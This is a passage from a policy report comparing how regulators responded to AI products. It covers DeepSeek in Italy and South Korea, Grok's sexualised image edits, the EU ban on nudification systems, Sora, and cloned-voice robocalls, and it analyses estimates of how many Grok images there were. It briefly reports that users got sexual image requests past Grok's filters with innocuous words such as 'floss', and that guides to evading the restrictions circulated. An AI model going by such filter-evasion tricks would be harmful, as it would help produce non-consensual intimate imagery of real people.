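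The ban was still in force in March 2026, more than a year after it was imposed. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), published in July 2026, describes the order but gives no sign that the authority has lifted it. The report also mentions no final decision in the investigation, 17 months after the order. By 14 February 2025, DeepSeek had added a section for European users to its privacy policy that linked purposes to legal bases, listed users' rights and disclosed storage in China. But even the December 2025 version did not clearly offer Europeans a way to keep their conversations out of training.

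Greece obtained a DeepSeek representative in the EU, which Italy had not. The digital rights group Homo Digitalis asked the Greek data protection authority to investigate DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, and the authority opened an inquiry on 6 February. It issued an order on 21 May, and DeepSeek had a representative within a week, almost four months after Italy's Garante had recorded that one was missing. The timing suggests that the order worked, but German authorities were also pressing the company. They had opened a joint investigation in February that covered the same gap, and Berlin's authority had asked DeepSeek in early May to comply or withdraw its apps.

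A representative gives authorities and users an address in the EU for questions and legal notices. It does not count as an establishment, so DeepSeek still has no lead authority and every national authority can act against it. By the Rome court's reasoning, opening an office in one EU country would change this immediately.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025. Its privacy policy, available only in Chinese and English, did not name a privacy officer or explain how the company would delete data, both of which Korean law requires. The policy also stated that DeepSeek would collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms" but gave no reason.

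South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent DeepSeek a formal inquiry on 31 January, by email because the company had no representative in the country. Within days it found that DeepSeek was passing data, including users' prompts, to other firms. Some of the data went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, part of the ByteDance group, which owns TikTok. DeepSeek said the transfers were for cloud and security services, but the PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the full text of prompts.

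On 15 February, DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores at the PIPC's request. The company did so voluntarily, as the PIPC had not issued an order. The removal blocked new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it. DeepSeek then appointed a local representative and conceded that it had partly neglected Korean law when it launched worldwide.

The fixes followed one at a time, while the inspection was still going on:

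- **17 March**: users could refuse to let DeepSeek train on their prompts.
- **28 March**: the company submitted a Korean privacy policy with the details the law requires. It said it had never collected keystroke data and had written that clause before settling what the service would collect.
- **10 April**: DeepSeek stopped new transfers of prompts to Volcano Engine.
- **Before the findings of 24 April**: it added an age check to enforce its own ban on users under 14 and repaired several security weaknesses.

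The PIPC published its findings on 24 April and recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and keep its Korean policy public. DeepSeek accepted on 28 April and reopened downloads the same day, 72 days after the suspension. Under Korea's privacy law, such recommendations have the force of a binding order once a company accepts them. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the PIPC planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

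The Korean suspension stopped only new downloads, so prompts from existing users could still go to Volcano Engine for another 54 days. DeepSeek had an estimated 1.21 million Korean users in late January, which left a large group exposed to the practice that had alarmed the regulator. The Italian order covered existing users as well, at least formally. But the Korean inspection changed how the service handled data, and the Italian order led to no comparable change.

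### Why the second Italian response was faster

The table counts days from each launch. For DeepSeek in Italy it uses 11 January 2025, when the company's app came out.

| | ChatGPT, Italy | DeepSeek, Italy | DeepSeek, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal questions | 125 | 17 | 16 |
| First restriction of any kind | 120 | 19 | 31 |
| First binding measure | 120 | 19 | 103 |
| Service fully restored | 149 | not restored | 103 |

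The Garante restricted DeepSeek about six times as fast as ChatGPT, counting from launch. Most of the difference came before the authority opened a file, because ChatGPT had been public for 110 days before the bug drew attention to it. With DeepSeek, the Garante sent its questions eight days after R1 came out and issued its order two days later. The authority acted quickly both times once something had alarmed it, but in 2025 that happened within days of the surge.

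One reason is that the Garante had already worked out how privacy law applied to a chatbot when it dealt with ChatGPT in 2023. The questions it sent DeepSeek about legal basis, training data and information for non-users closely follow its objections to ChatGPT. It had also published its €15 million fine over ChatGPT less than six weeks earlier, and no court had yet suspended the fine.

The breaches were also easy to prove. Anyone could see that the privacy policy was in English only and find its passage about storage in China, and whether DeepSeek had an EU representative was a yes-or-no question. The Garante could establish these points without a technical inspection or internal documents, whereas finding out what DeepSeek had trained its model on could have taken months. The lack of a representative made an emergency order simpler, but it obstructed ordinary enforcement. Luxembourg's authority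 complained on 3 February that without a representative it was hard, if not impossible, for people to use their rights.

DeepSeek's reply then left the regulator with no reason to wait. The companies had 20 days to respond, and asking for more time or answering only in part might well have delayed the order by weeks. Instead, they denied operating in the country, although their website was working there.

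The Garante's speed against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, may reflect fears about China rather than lessons from the ChatGPT case, and comparing the two cases cannot separate these explanations. Within weeks, several governments had banned DeepSeek from official devices over fears of espionage, and the Garante asked specifically about servers in China. An authority might have moved just as quickly against a Chinese chatbot in 2022, with no precedent to follow, and more slowly against an American start-up in 2025 with the same gaps in its paperwork.

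The Garante is also an unusual regulator. Authorities in Ireland, France and Croatia were questioning DeepSeek, or preparing to, within about two weeks of R1's release, but only Italy imposed a ban in January. The Italian dates show how quickly a willing authority can act under the GDPR, and the typical European response was much slower. Both cases involve new products from companies with no EU establishment, so they are weak evidence of how fast regulators would respond to a new feature on a platform the Irish regulator already supervises.

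### Why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul but not in Rome

*DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the difference to enforcement leverage, accountability structures and market incentives. The PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, so DeepSeek had reason to expect consequences. The PIPC also had a local representative to contact during its inspection, which no European authority had until late May. Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek, whose app was already the country's second most used generative AI service in January. DeepSeek's later growth came mostly from outside the West, so it could treat European markets as optional.

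The study acknowledges that the same facts could describe a small company dealing with a dozen regulators at once and choosing where to start. The order of events partly supports this more generous reading. DeepSeek sent its denial to Rome by 30 January, a day before the Korean inquiry arrived and only days after the app became popular worldwide. By mid-February it was rewriting its European privacy policy and suspending its Korean downloads. The company may have become more cooperative everywhere as it built up a legal staff, and Rome may have had the bad luck to ask first. If so, timing partly explains the difference, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek still had no deal with the Garante a year later.

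The two regulators also approached the company differently. The PIPC negotiated a suspension that did not affect existing users and let DeepSeek fix its faults during the inspection so that it could reopen. The Garante banned the service within two days of first questioning the company. DeepSeek had rejected European law before the ban, and OpenAI cooperated within days of a ban imposed without any prior questions, so these cases don't show that negotiation produces cooperation or that bans produce defiance.

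OpenAI, however, had more to gain in Italy than DeepSeek did. It was setting up its European headquarters in Dublin, and a settlement with the Garante would help it with every other European authority. Satisfying the Garante would have restored DeepSeek's access to only one country, while a dozen other European inquiries continued with no lead authority to close them together. In Korea, by contrast, a single regulator could restore access to the whole market. The Garante's main threat was to cut DeepSeek off from Italian users, but DeepSeek had already told the regulator that it had no plans to enter the Italian market.

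## Case histories of image generators and voice cloning

When the Grok scandal began, X already had an EU headquarters in Dublin, unlike OpenAI and DeepSeek when their chatbots took off. The European Commission had also been investigating X since December 2023. Regulators therefore knew whom to contact, and several did so within two weeks. Most of their investigations were still open eleven months later.

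### How the Grok surge began

Grok could edit photographs long before the scandal. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) traces the feature's history. The chatbot gained an image generator in August 2024. From about April 2025, users of X could also tell the @Grok account to edit a picture, and the account posted the result in the same public thread. In July 2025, xAI introduced a better model, Grok Imagine, which kept a person's face recognisable after an edit.

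On 23 and 24 December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including those other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. In the following days, users found that innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" got requests for sexual images past the filters.

The button, where accounts usually begin, can't fully explain the surge, because most of the images that caused alarm came through the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photographs for about eight months. The button probably made many more people aware of what Grok could do, and they then copied one another in public. If we count from when Grok gained this ability, regulators took about eight months longer to respond than the dates below suggest.

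### The first five weeks

Most of the official dates in the table come from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). The second column gives the number of days from 24 December.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | 4 | X starts its crisis protocol |
| 2 January | 9 | Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate |
| 3 January | 10 | India's IT ministry sends X a formal notice |
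| 5 January | 12 | Ofcom contacts X and xAI |
| 8 January | 15 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok; X and xAI restrict the @Grok account |
| 10 January | 17 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | 18 | Malaysia restricts access to Grok |
| 12 January | 19 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | 21 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
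| 15 January | 22 | Canada's privacy commissioner opens an investigation |
| 26 January | 33 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings |

The early steps varied greatly in force. Paris prosecutors, who already had an inquiry into X under way, responded to complaints from French lawmakers. India's ministry demanded a report on what X had done to stop obscene material, and by 8 January the government was reportedly not fully satisfied with the answer. The Commission's order of the same day was, strictly speaking, the first binding measure in the EU. But it only extended an earlier order to preserve evidence and did nothing for the people in the photographs. A spokesperson said it did not signal a new investigation.

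Indonesia was the first country to block access, 17 days after the button appeared. Malaysia followed a day later and said it would keep the restriction until X and xAI had effective safeguards, particularly for images of women and children. Both governments restored access within about three weeks. Neither had to finish an investigation first, whereas Ofcom would have needed a court order to block the service.

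X and xAI imposed their first restrictions on 8 January, when they stopped non-subscribers from generating images through @Grok and blocked the account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes. News reports generally date the subscriber limit to 9 January. These restrictions did not cover other ways of using the tool. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* reported that the chatbot produced sexualised images privately on request until 14 January. That day, xAI extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to Grok's website and app and to the chatbot inside X.

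The reach of the 14 January measures was also unclear. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that its block applied to all users, but Reuters quoted the company as saying it blocked images of people in skimpy clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming any. Both statements could be true if xAI blocked explicit images everywhere and bikini images only in some countries.

Reuters called the retreat a rare win for regulators. The order of events supports that, since X's broadest restriction came within four days of two national blocks and two days after Ofcom opened its case. But X also faced hostile press coverage almost everywhere, and on 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their app store rules. Removal from the app stores would have hurt X far more than losing Grok's Indonesian users. Regulators probably sped up the change, but the dates alone cannot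 show by how much.

### Where the Grok cases stand

**Canada** was the first of these authorities to reach findings, on 11 June 2026, 147 days after it opened its case. The commissioner found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by failing to obtain valid consent from the people in the images and by using personal information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

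The companies' main defence was that users were responsible for the images, because users chose the photographs and typed the requests, often for personal or artistic purposes, which the Canadian law does not regulate. The commissioner answered that X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it, offered it commercially, collected the photographs and made the edits possible. Accepting the companies' argument would have required a regulator to pursue users one by one, which no authority could do as fast as the images were appearing.

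The commissioner also judged the company's response too slow. X had started its crisis protocol on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce technical limits. X later said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed out that X had not said how many violations there were before the cut, and that users could still make and share such images.

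The first recommendation was to suspend Grok Imagine in all the companies' products until they could prove their safeguards worked. X and xAI refused, saying their new safeguards made a suspension unnecessary, but they accepted the other recommendations. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), they promised quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fully resolved the problem. The commissioner could do no more, because Canadian law gives the office no power to issue orders. The report therefore classed the complaint as well-founded but not resolved. Canada reached a conclusion faster than Britain or the EU, but theirs could have more force.

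**Britain's** case has become narrower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) at first covered X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from it, assess risks to children, and protect children from harmful content such as pornography. While gathering evidence, officials found that X's age check sometimes failed to keep unverified accounts from reaching pornography. X fixed the fault at once. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation on duties to children without making findings. It kept the part on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

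Ofcom said narrowing the investigation would help it to progress "in a timely and efficient way", though the change could also be read as a retreat. The age-check fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, but officials had spent part of nine months on it. A broad investigation opened in a hurry may well pick up such problems. Ofcom planned a further update before the end of 2026.

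The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. It is also examining whether X sent it a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome on 3 December 2026, 311 days after the proceedings opened. She calls the case a stress test for the Digital Services Act because the images are most clearly illegal when they show children. She also notes that the US administration has been pressing Europe to scale back its enforcement of the law.

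**France** has taken the most coercive steps. French police, with Europol, searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which drew on Deutsche Welle. The inquiry covers far more than deepfakes, including Holocaust denial by the chatbot and claims that X boosted far-right content. Musk, who owns X, failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on 7 May prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Formal investigation precedes any trial and can last for years.

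In the United States, no federal regulator had responded officially by 16 January. California's governor asked the state's attorney general to investigate xAI on 14 January. On 23 November, 334 days after the button appeared, Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), an automated summary of a Wired article, reports the states' allegation, still to be proved, that Grok's designers deliberately chose weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product.

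None of these cases has shown that the problem is over. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported Wired's finding that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the January restrictions were circulating publicly. SpaceX told investors that its legal exposure over Grok could exceed €460 million, so the slow cases may be affecting the company's decisions before they end.

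### The EU ban on "nudification" systems

In January 2026 the EU's AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes but had no rule against making nude images of adults without their consent. The Digital Services Act applied to X, but its strictest duties cover only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which leaves out small websites built to undress people in photographs.

Lawmakers closed part of this gap quickly because they already had a suitable bill. On 19 November 2025, five weeks before the Grok surge, the Commission had proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its obligations. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a ban on nudification to the bill. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament did so on 26 March. They reached a political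 agreement on 7 May, 134 days after X added the button.

The ban did not apply for another 209 days. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. Companies had until 2 December to comply. The political argument therefore took less time than the formalities and the transition period combined.

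The same law delayed the AI Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Some of the 423 votes for the package may have been cast for the delay, so the total does not show how many members supported the ban. A separate bill would probably have taken longer, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, depending on which limit applies under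 the AI Act's penalty rules.

Many general image generators could produce such material if somebody tried hard enough, so the law limits when a provider is liable. A provider breaks the ban in either of these situations:

1. **Intended purpose.** Generating the forbidden material is what the system is for, as with an app sold to undress people.
2. **Foreseeable misuse without safeguards.** The system's design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

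Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so someone who produces such an image by accident does not violate it.

The exception covers only systems with "adequate" safeguards. A recital, a passage explaining how to read the law, calls measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. It lists examples such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. It also takes into account how a provider distributes its system, because the developer of a downloadable model cannot correct copies that other people are running.

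Under this test, the assessment of Grok's conduct in January would have depended on its safeguards. Undressing people was not Grok's stated purpose, but by the end of December the outcome was plainly foreseeable and reproducible. A regulator could have pointed to the filters that failed on words like "floss" and to the eleven days between the crisis protocol and the first technical limits. The company could have replied that it did correct the misuse, and the law does not set a number of days for doing so.

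A good part of the January wave might have fallen outside the ban anyway. For adults, the ban covers only explicit sexual activity and images showing the genitals, pubic area, anus, or exposed buttocks or female breasts. The recital expressly excludes realistic, partly nude images that do not show these parts. Editing a photo to put a woman in an ordinary bikini is therefore generally lawful under the AI Act, though it may break privacy law or national criminal law. Such edits were a large part of the scandal, and X's announcement of 14 January specifically mentioned bikinis. Images of children fall under the separate prohibition, which uses the EU's criminal-law definition of abuse material.

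The new law gives the Commission the powers of a market regulator over AI systems built into very large platforms. Officials would start with the platform's risk reports under the Digital Services Act, but in the case of Grok on X, those reports had never mentioned Grok.

The ban's first day showed that its effect depends on enforcement. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The investigators uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated image to ten sites to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

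That test is limited because it used an invented face, and the ban protects only identifiable people. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* explains that "identifiable" means the same as in the GDPR, so undressing an invented person is legal. A site could in theory accept the invented face and refuse a real one, but this is unlikely because the investigators found that the sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. They suggested that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test the sites with real images that people have donated.

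On the same day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, which it could have done before the ban. Its draft guidelines on the new prohibitions are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers don't yet have final advice on which safeguards are adequate.

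Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of existing ones. Existing law already gave the Commission a strong case to investigate Grok, and that investigation has not yet finished. The ban does fill a gap for the small websites, since the AI Act previously gave authorities no basis for removing them from the market.

### ChatGPT's image generator and Sora

Popularity alone does not bring a fast response. The ChatGPT image generator of March 2025 had 130 million users in a week, but no regulator appears to have issued an emergency order over it. It was best known for turning family photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Many artists objected, but copyright generally protects particular works and not a style, as an official told Japan's parliament in April. Most of the people in the pictures had also chosen to appear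 in them.

The Sora app raised clearer legal problems. After its launch on 30 September 2025, users filled it with videos of well-known characters, many of them from Japanese games and cartoons. OpenAI had initially expected rights holders to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear. On 3 October, Sam Altman promised them more control, closer to an opt-in system. On 6 October, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American film studios, demanded immediate action.

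On about 10 October, Minoru Kiuchi, Japan's minister responsible for intellectual property and AI strategy, said the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright of Japanese works. This was ten days after the launch, faster than Ofcom's first contact with X over Grok, and before OpenAI had released the app in Japan, but it was only a request. At the end of October a Japanese trade body, the Content Overseas Distribution Association, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works for training without permission.

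The response was softer partly because of who can enforce the law. Copyright mostly belongs to private owners, who can negotiate or sue, and few countries have a regulator that can, within days, order a company to stop infringing. Owners also stood to gain from negotiating, since OpenAI might pay to license their characters. Private objections also worked for depictions of real people, as when OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in mid-October after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

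Grok's victims had no such bargaining position. They were mostly private individuals who had not consented, and sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in several countries. Authorities could condemn the images without first settling a difficult legal question, which probably explains more of their speed than the number of people using the tool. The investigations then took a long time because proving that a company failed in its duties is harder than recognising an illegal image.

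### Voice cloning and the New Hampshire call

American regulators acted on voice cloning within weeks of one prominent incident, but more than a year after the technology had become easy to misuse. ElevenLabs, a start-up whose software can imitate a voice from a short recording, opened its tool to the public in January 2023. Within days, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were posting clips of cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent text. On 30 January the company acknowledged that misuse was growing, and soon limited cloning to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily.

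No regulator restricted the tool. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, warned that fraudsters could clone a relative's voice and phone the family to ask for money. In November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into how AI might affect unwanted automated calls, known as robocalls.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their votes for the November election, although people who vote in the primary can also vote in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording for about $150. He later said he wanted to warn the public about AI.

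On 8 February, 18 days after the call, the FCC announced that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers AI-generated voices. The law restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The FCC declared that a cloned voice is artificial, even if it sounds exactly like a real person. The ruling took effect immediately.

The FCC could move this quickly because it was interpreting an existing law, so it did not need a new act of Congress or a new regulation with its own transition period. The phrase "artificial voice" was broad enough to include a technology that did not exist in 1991, and the penalties were already in place. The FCC had also asked this question in its November 2023 inquiry and collected public comments on it, so the 18 days cover only the last stage of work that had begun more than two months before the call.

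The ruling is also narrow. It covers phone calls, but not the cloning tools themselves or fake audio on social media. The Biden call would probably have been unlawful without the ruling, because the message was prerecorded and the call displayed a false caller number. The FCC based its later penalties on caller identification rules, not on the new interpretation. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million in August 2024. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, 249 days after the call.

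New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary did not count as a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate there. A jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, almost 17 months after the call. Kramer said afterwards that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

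The FCC's ruling came soon enough after the Biden call to be one of the fastest legal clarifications that any AI product has prompted. But it came 374 days after 30 January 2023, when ElevenLabs publicly acknowledged the misuse of its tool, and that is slightly longer than the EU took to ban nudification systems after the Grok surge. The longer count is not entirely fair to the FCC, which had no duty to police celebrity clips on an internet forum. Still, the 1991 law had the same wording in January 2023, so the commission could have issued the same interpretation then, and families who received calls in the cloned voices of relatives that year did not have the benefit of it.

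## Response times compared with adoption, and the harm in between

Each cell in the table below gives two numbers of days, the first counted from launch and the second from the surge date. ChatGPT's surge date is about 5 December 2022, when it had a million users, and DeepSeek's is 20 January 2025, when R1 came out. Grok's launch date is 24 December 2025, when X added the "Edit Image" button. Its surge date is 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that the chatbot had made, and use took off, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The voice-cloning row has no user count, so its first number counts from 30 January 2023, when ElevenLabs acknowledged misuse of its tool, and its second from the fake Biden call a year later. A dash means that the step did not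 happen or has no known date.

| Case | First contact | First binding measure | Final decision | Rule change | Best count of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 125 / 120 | 120 / 115 | 703 / 698, later annulled | 976 / 971 (EU duties for general-purpose models) | 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the order; 200 million weekly users worldwide shortly before the fine; about 10% of the world's adults at the rule change |
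| DeepSeek, Italy | 17 / 8 | 19 / 10 | none by July 2026 (over 530 / 520) | – | 16 million downloads worldwide at first contact; over 20 million daily users a day after the order |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 16 / 11 | 103 / 98 | 99 / 94 | – | 1.21 million users in South Korea in late January |
| Grok, Britain | 12 / 5 | at most 32 / 25 (demand for information) | none by 14 October 2026 (294 / 287) | 44 / 37 (offence of creating intimate images) | 83.5 million monthly users worldwide, for all purposes |
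| Grok, EU | 15 / 8 | 15 / 8 (order to keep documents) | none by 3 December 2026 (344 / 337) | 343 / 336 (nudification ban) | as above |
| Grok, Canada | 22 / 15 | – | 169 / 162 | – | as above |
| Grok, Indonesia | – | 17 / 10 (block) | – | – | as above |
| Voice cloning, US | – | – | 605 / 249 (fine for the Biden call) | 374 / 18 | none |

The time from surge to first contact fell from 120 days for ChatGPT to eight for DeepSeek in Italy and five for Grok in Britain. That is a large improvement, but three cases under different authorities are not enough to establish a trend. The table also leaves out surges that no regulator pursued, such as ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025, so the typical response is slower than these rows suggest.

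The products also spread faster, which cancels much of the gain. ChatGPT went from one million users to between 30 and 100 million in its first two months, or five to seven doublings, and the Garante's order came two months after that. DeepSeek's app went from about 0.3 million downloads just before R1 came out to 16 million eight days later, or nearly six doublings, and the order followed within two days. The comparison is rough because it mixes users with downloads. The Garante cut its response time from 115 days to ten, but DeepSeek had by then grown about as much as ChatGPT had.

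Regulators had even less time to respond to Grok. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from the @Grok account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold rise. Ofcom's first contact, the fastest of the three, came midway through the second period.

Final decisions have not sped up in the same way. The Garante took 703 days to decide the ChatGPT case, and the DeepSeek and Grok inquiries in Italy, Britain and Brussels have no known outcome. Procedure is part of the reason. Before Ofcom can rule against a company, it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond in full. It warned in February that such cases take "typically months". Its researchers also ran a behavioural audit in February and March, testing X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two authorities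 finished sooner, South Korea's after 99 days and Canada's after 169, but both issued recommendations that the company could refuse. An authority that plans to impose a large fine has to expect an appeal, which is a reason to take longer.

Regulators responded fastest when they could use a law that had already been passed. On 6 February 2026, 37 days after the Grok surge, it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. Parliament had passed that offence in 2025, so ministers only had to bring it into force. The FCC's 18-day response also relied on a 1991 law. After ChatGPT's launch, China and the EU had to write new rules. China's rules on generative AI took effect after 258 days, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models after 976.

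### Regulatory events before and after ChatGPT

Case histories can't show whether regulators in general became more active after ChatGPT. One independent researcher has tried to measure this by hand-compiling a list of AI regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 and comparing them with Google searches and news coverage from GDELT, a worldwide database of news articles. The rate of events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 a month after it, or from about 14 events in nearly eight years to about 37 in three years.

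The rise is large, but the series can't show that the launch caused it. The method compares two periods without a comparison group, so anything else that changed around the end of 2022 could have produced the same jump. Search interest, news coverage and AI capabilities were all rising at the time, and the researcher's own tests did not establish whether public attention led to regulation or rose alongside it. Some later events were also under way before the launch. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and a version of it would probably have become law without ChatGPT.

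The list is also a small selection. It has about one event a month, while US federal agencies alone issued 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Someone choosing by hand may well remember recent events better than those of 2016. The series also gives the same weight to events of very different force, and it measures how often authorities acted, which is little help in judging how soon they acted after any particular release.

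It did find that news coverage of AI was most positive in the period when regulation sped up, and that the volume of coverage had no predictive value once the researcher accounted for search interest. If that holds up, regulators may respond to a product's prominence as much as to reports of harm. The Grok cases, though, fit the usual explanation, in which harm comes first and regulators respond to it.

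### Counts of the Grok images

Grok is the only case with a count of harm from the days between the surge and the regulators' first steps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that the @Grok account posted from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaling this up to all 4.6 million gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,338 of children, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

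According to Red Hot Cyber, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model classified each image by whether it was photorealistic and sexualised and by how old the person looked, and people then checked the images of children by hand. The 23,338 figure excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

The main figure, a 65% share, comes from 20,000 images drawn at random, so its sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The figure for children rests on only 101 images, so it is proportionally much less certain, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

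The classifier is a larger source of error. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were really sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model found. With that score, the true total could be about 10% below or above the count, so a realistic range is 2.7 to 3.3 million. The hand check removed false alarms among the images of children, but it could not find any sexualised images of children that the model had missed.

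The definition of a sexualized image matters more than either kind of error. CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the total includes pictures of invented people and pictures that users made of themselves. The three million figure is therefore not a count of victims or of illegal images.

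Two other analyses help to check the CCDH figures.

| Analysis | Period | Images examined | How they were sorted | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | GPT-4.1-mini; images of children checked by hand | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Two AI models; a selection checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
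| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Google's Gemini; 100 images checked by hand | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Computer Weekly applied AI Forensics' 53% figure to 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, but *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the group's own report, shows that it refers to a separate set of 20,000 images. AI Forensics used the 50,000 posts to study who was asking Grok for what.

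Much of the gap between the shares comes from whom each analysis counted. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, so about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire. This is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found using different models on a different set of images. They applied their share to the 4.4 million images posted from 31 December to 8 January and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. CCDH's total is higher mainly because it includes men and children and uses a broader definition.

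The figure for children is less certain. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among the 20,000, which would scale up in the same way to about 7,000 images, compared with CCDH's 23,000. The periods and definitions differ, so the gap doesn't show that either estimate is wrong, but the uncertainty is a factor of three rather than the 20% or so expected from sampling error alone.

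Bouchaud also provides the best evidence about consent. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replied to somebody else's post. These percentages cover all posts mentioning Grok, of which about a quarter or more asked for an image, but they still make it unlikely that most people were editing pictures of themselves.

None of the three analyses covers images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. xAI said it had extended its block to both on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that both still allowed users to generate sexual content. Nobody outside the company knows how many more images people made there.

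### How many images existed at each regulatory step

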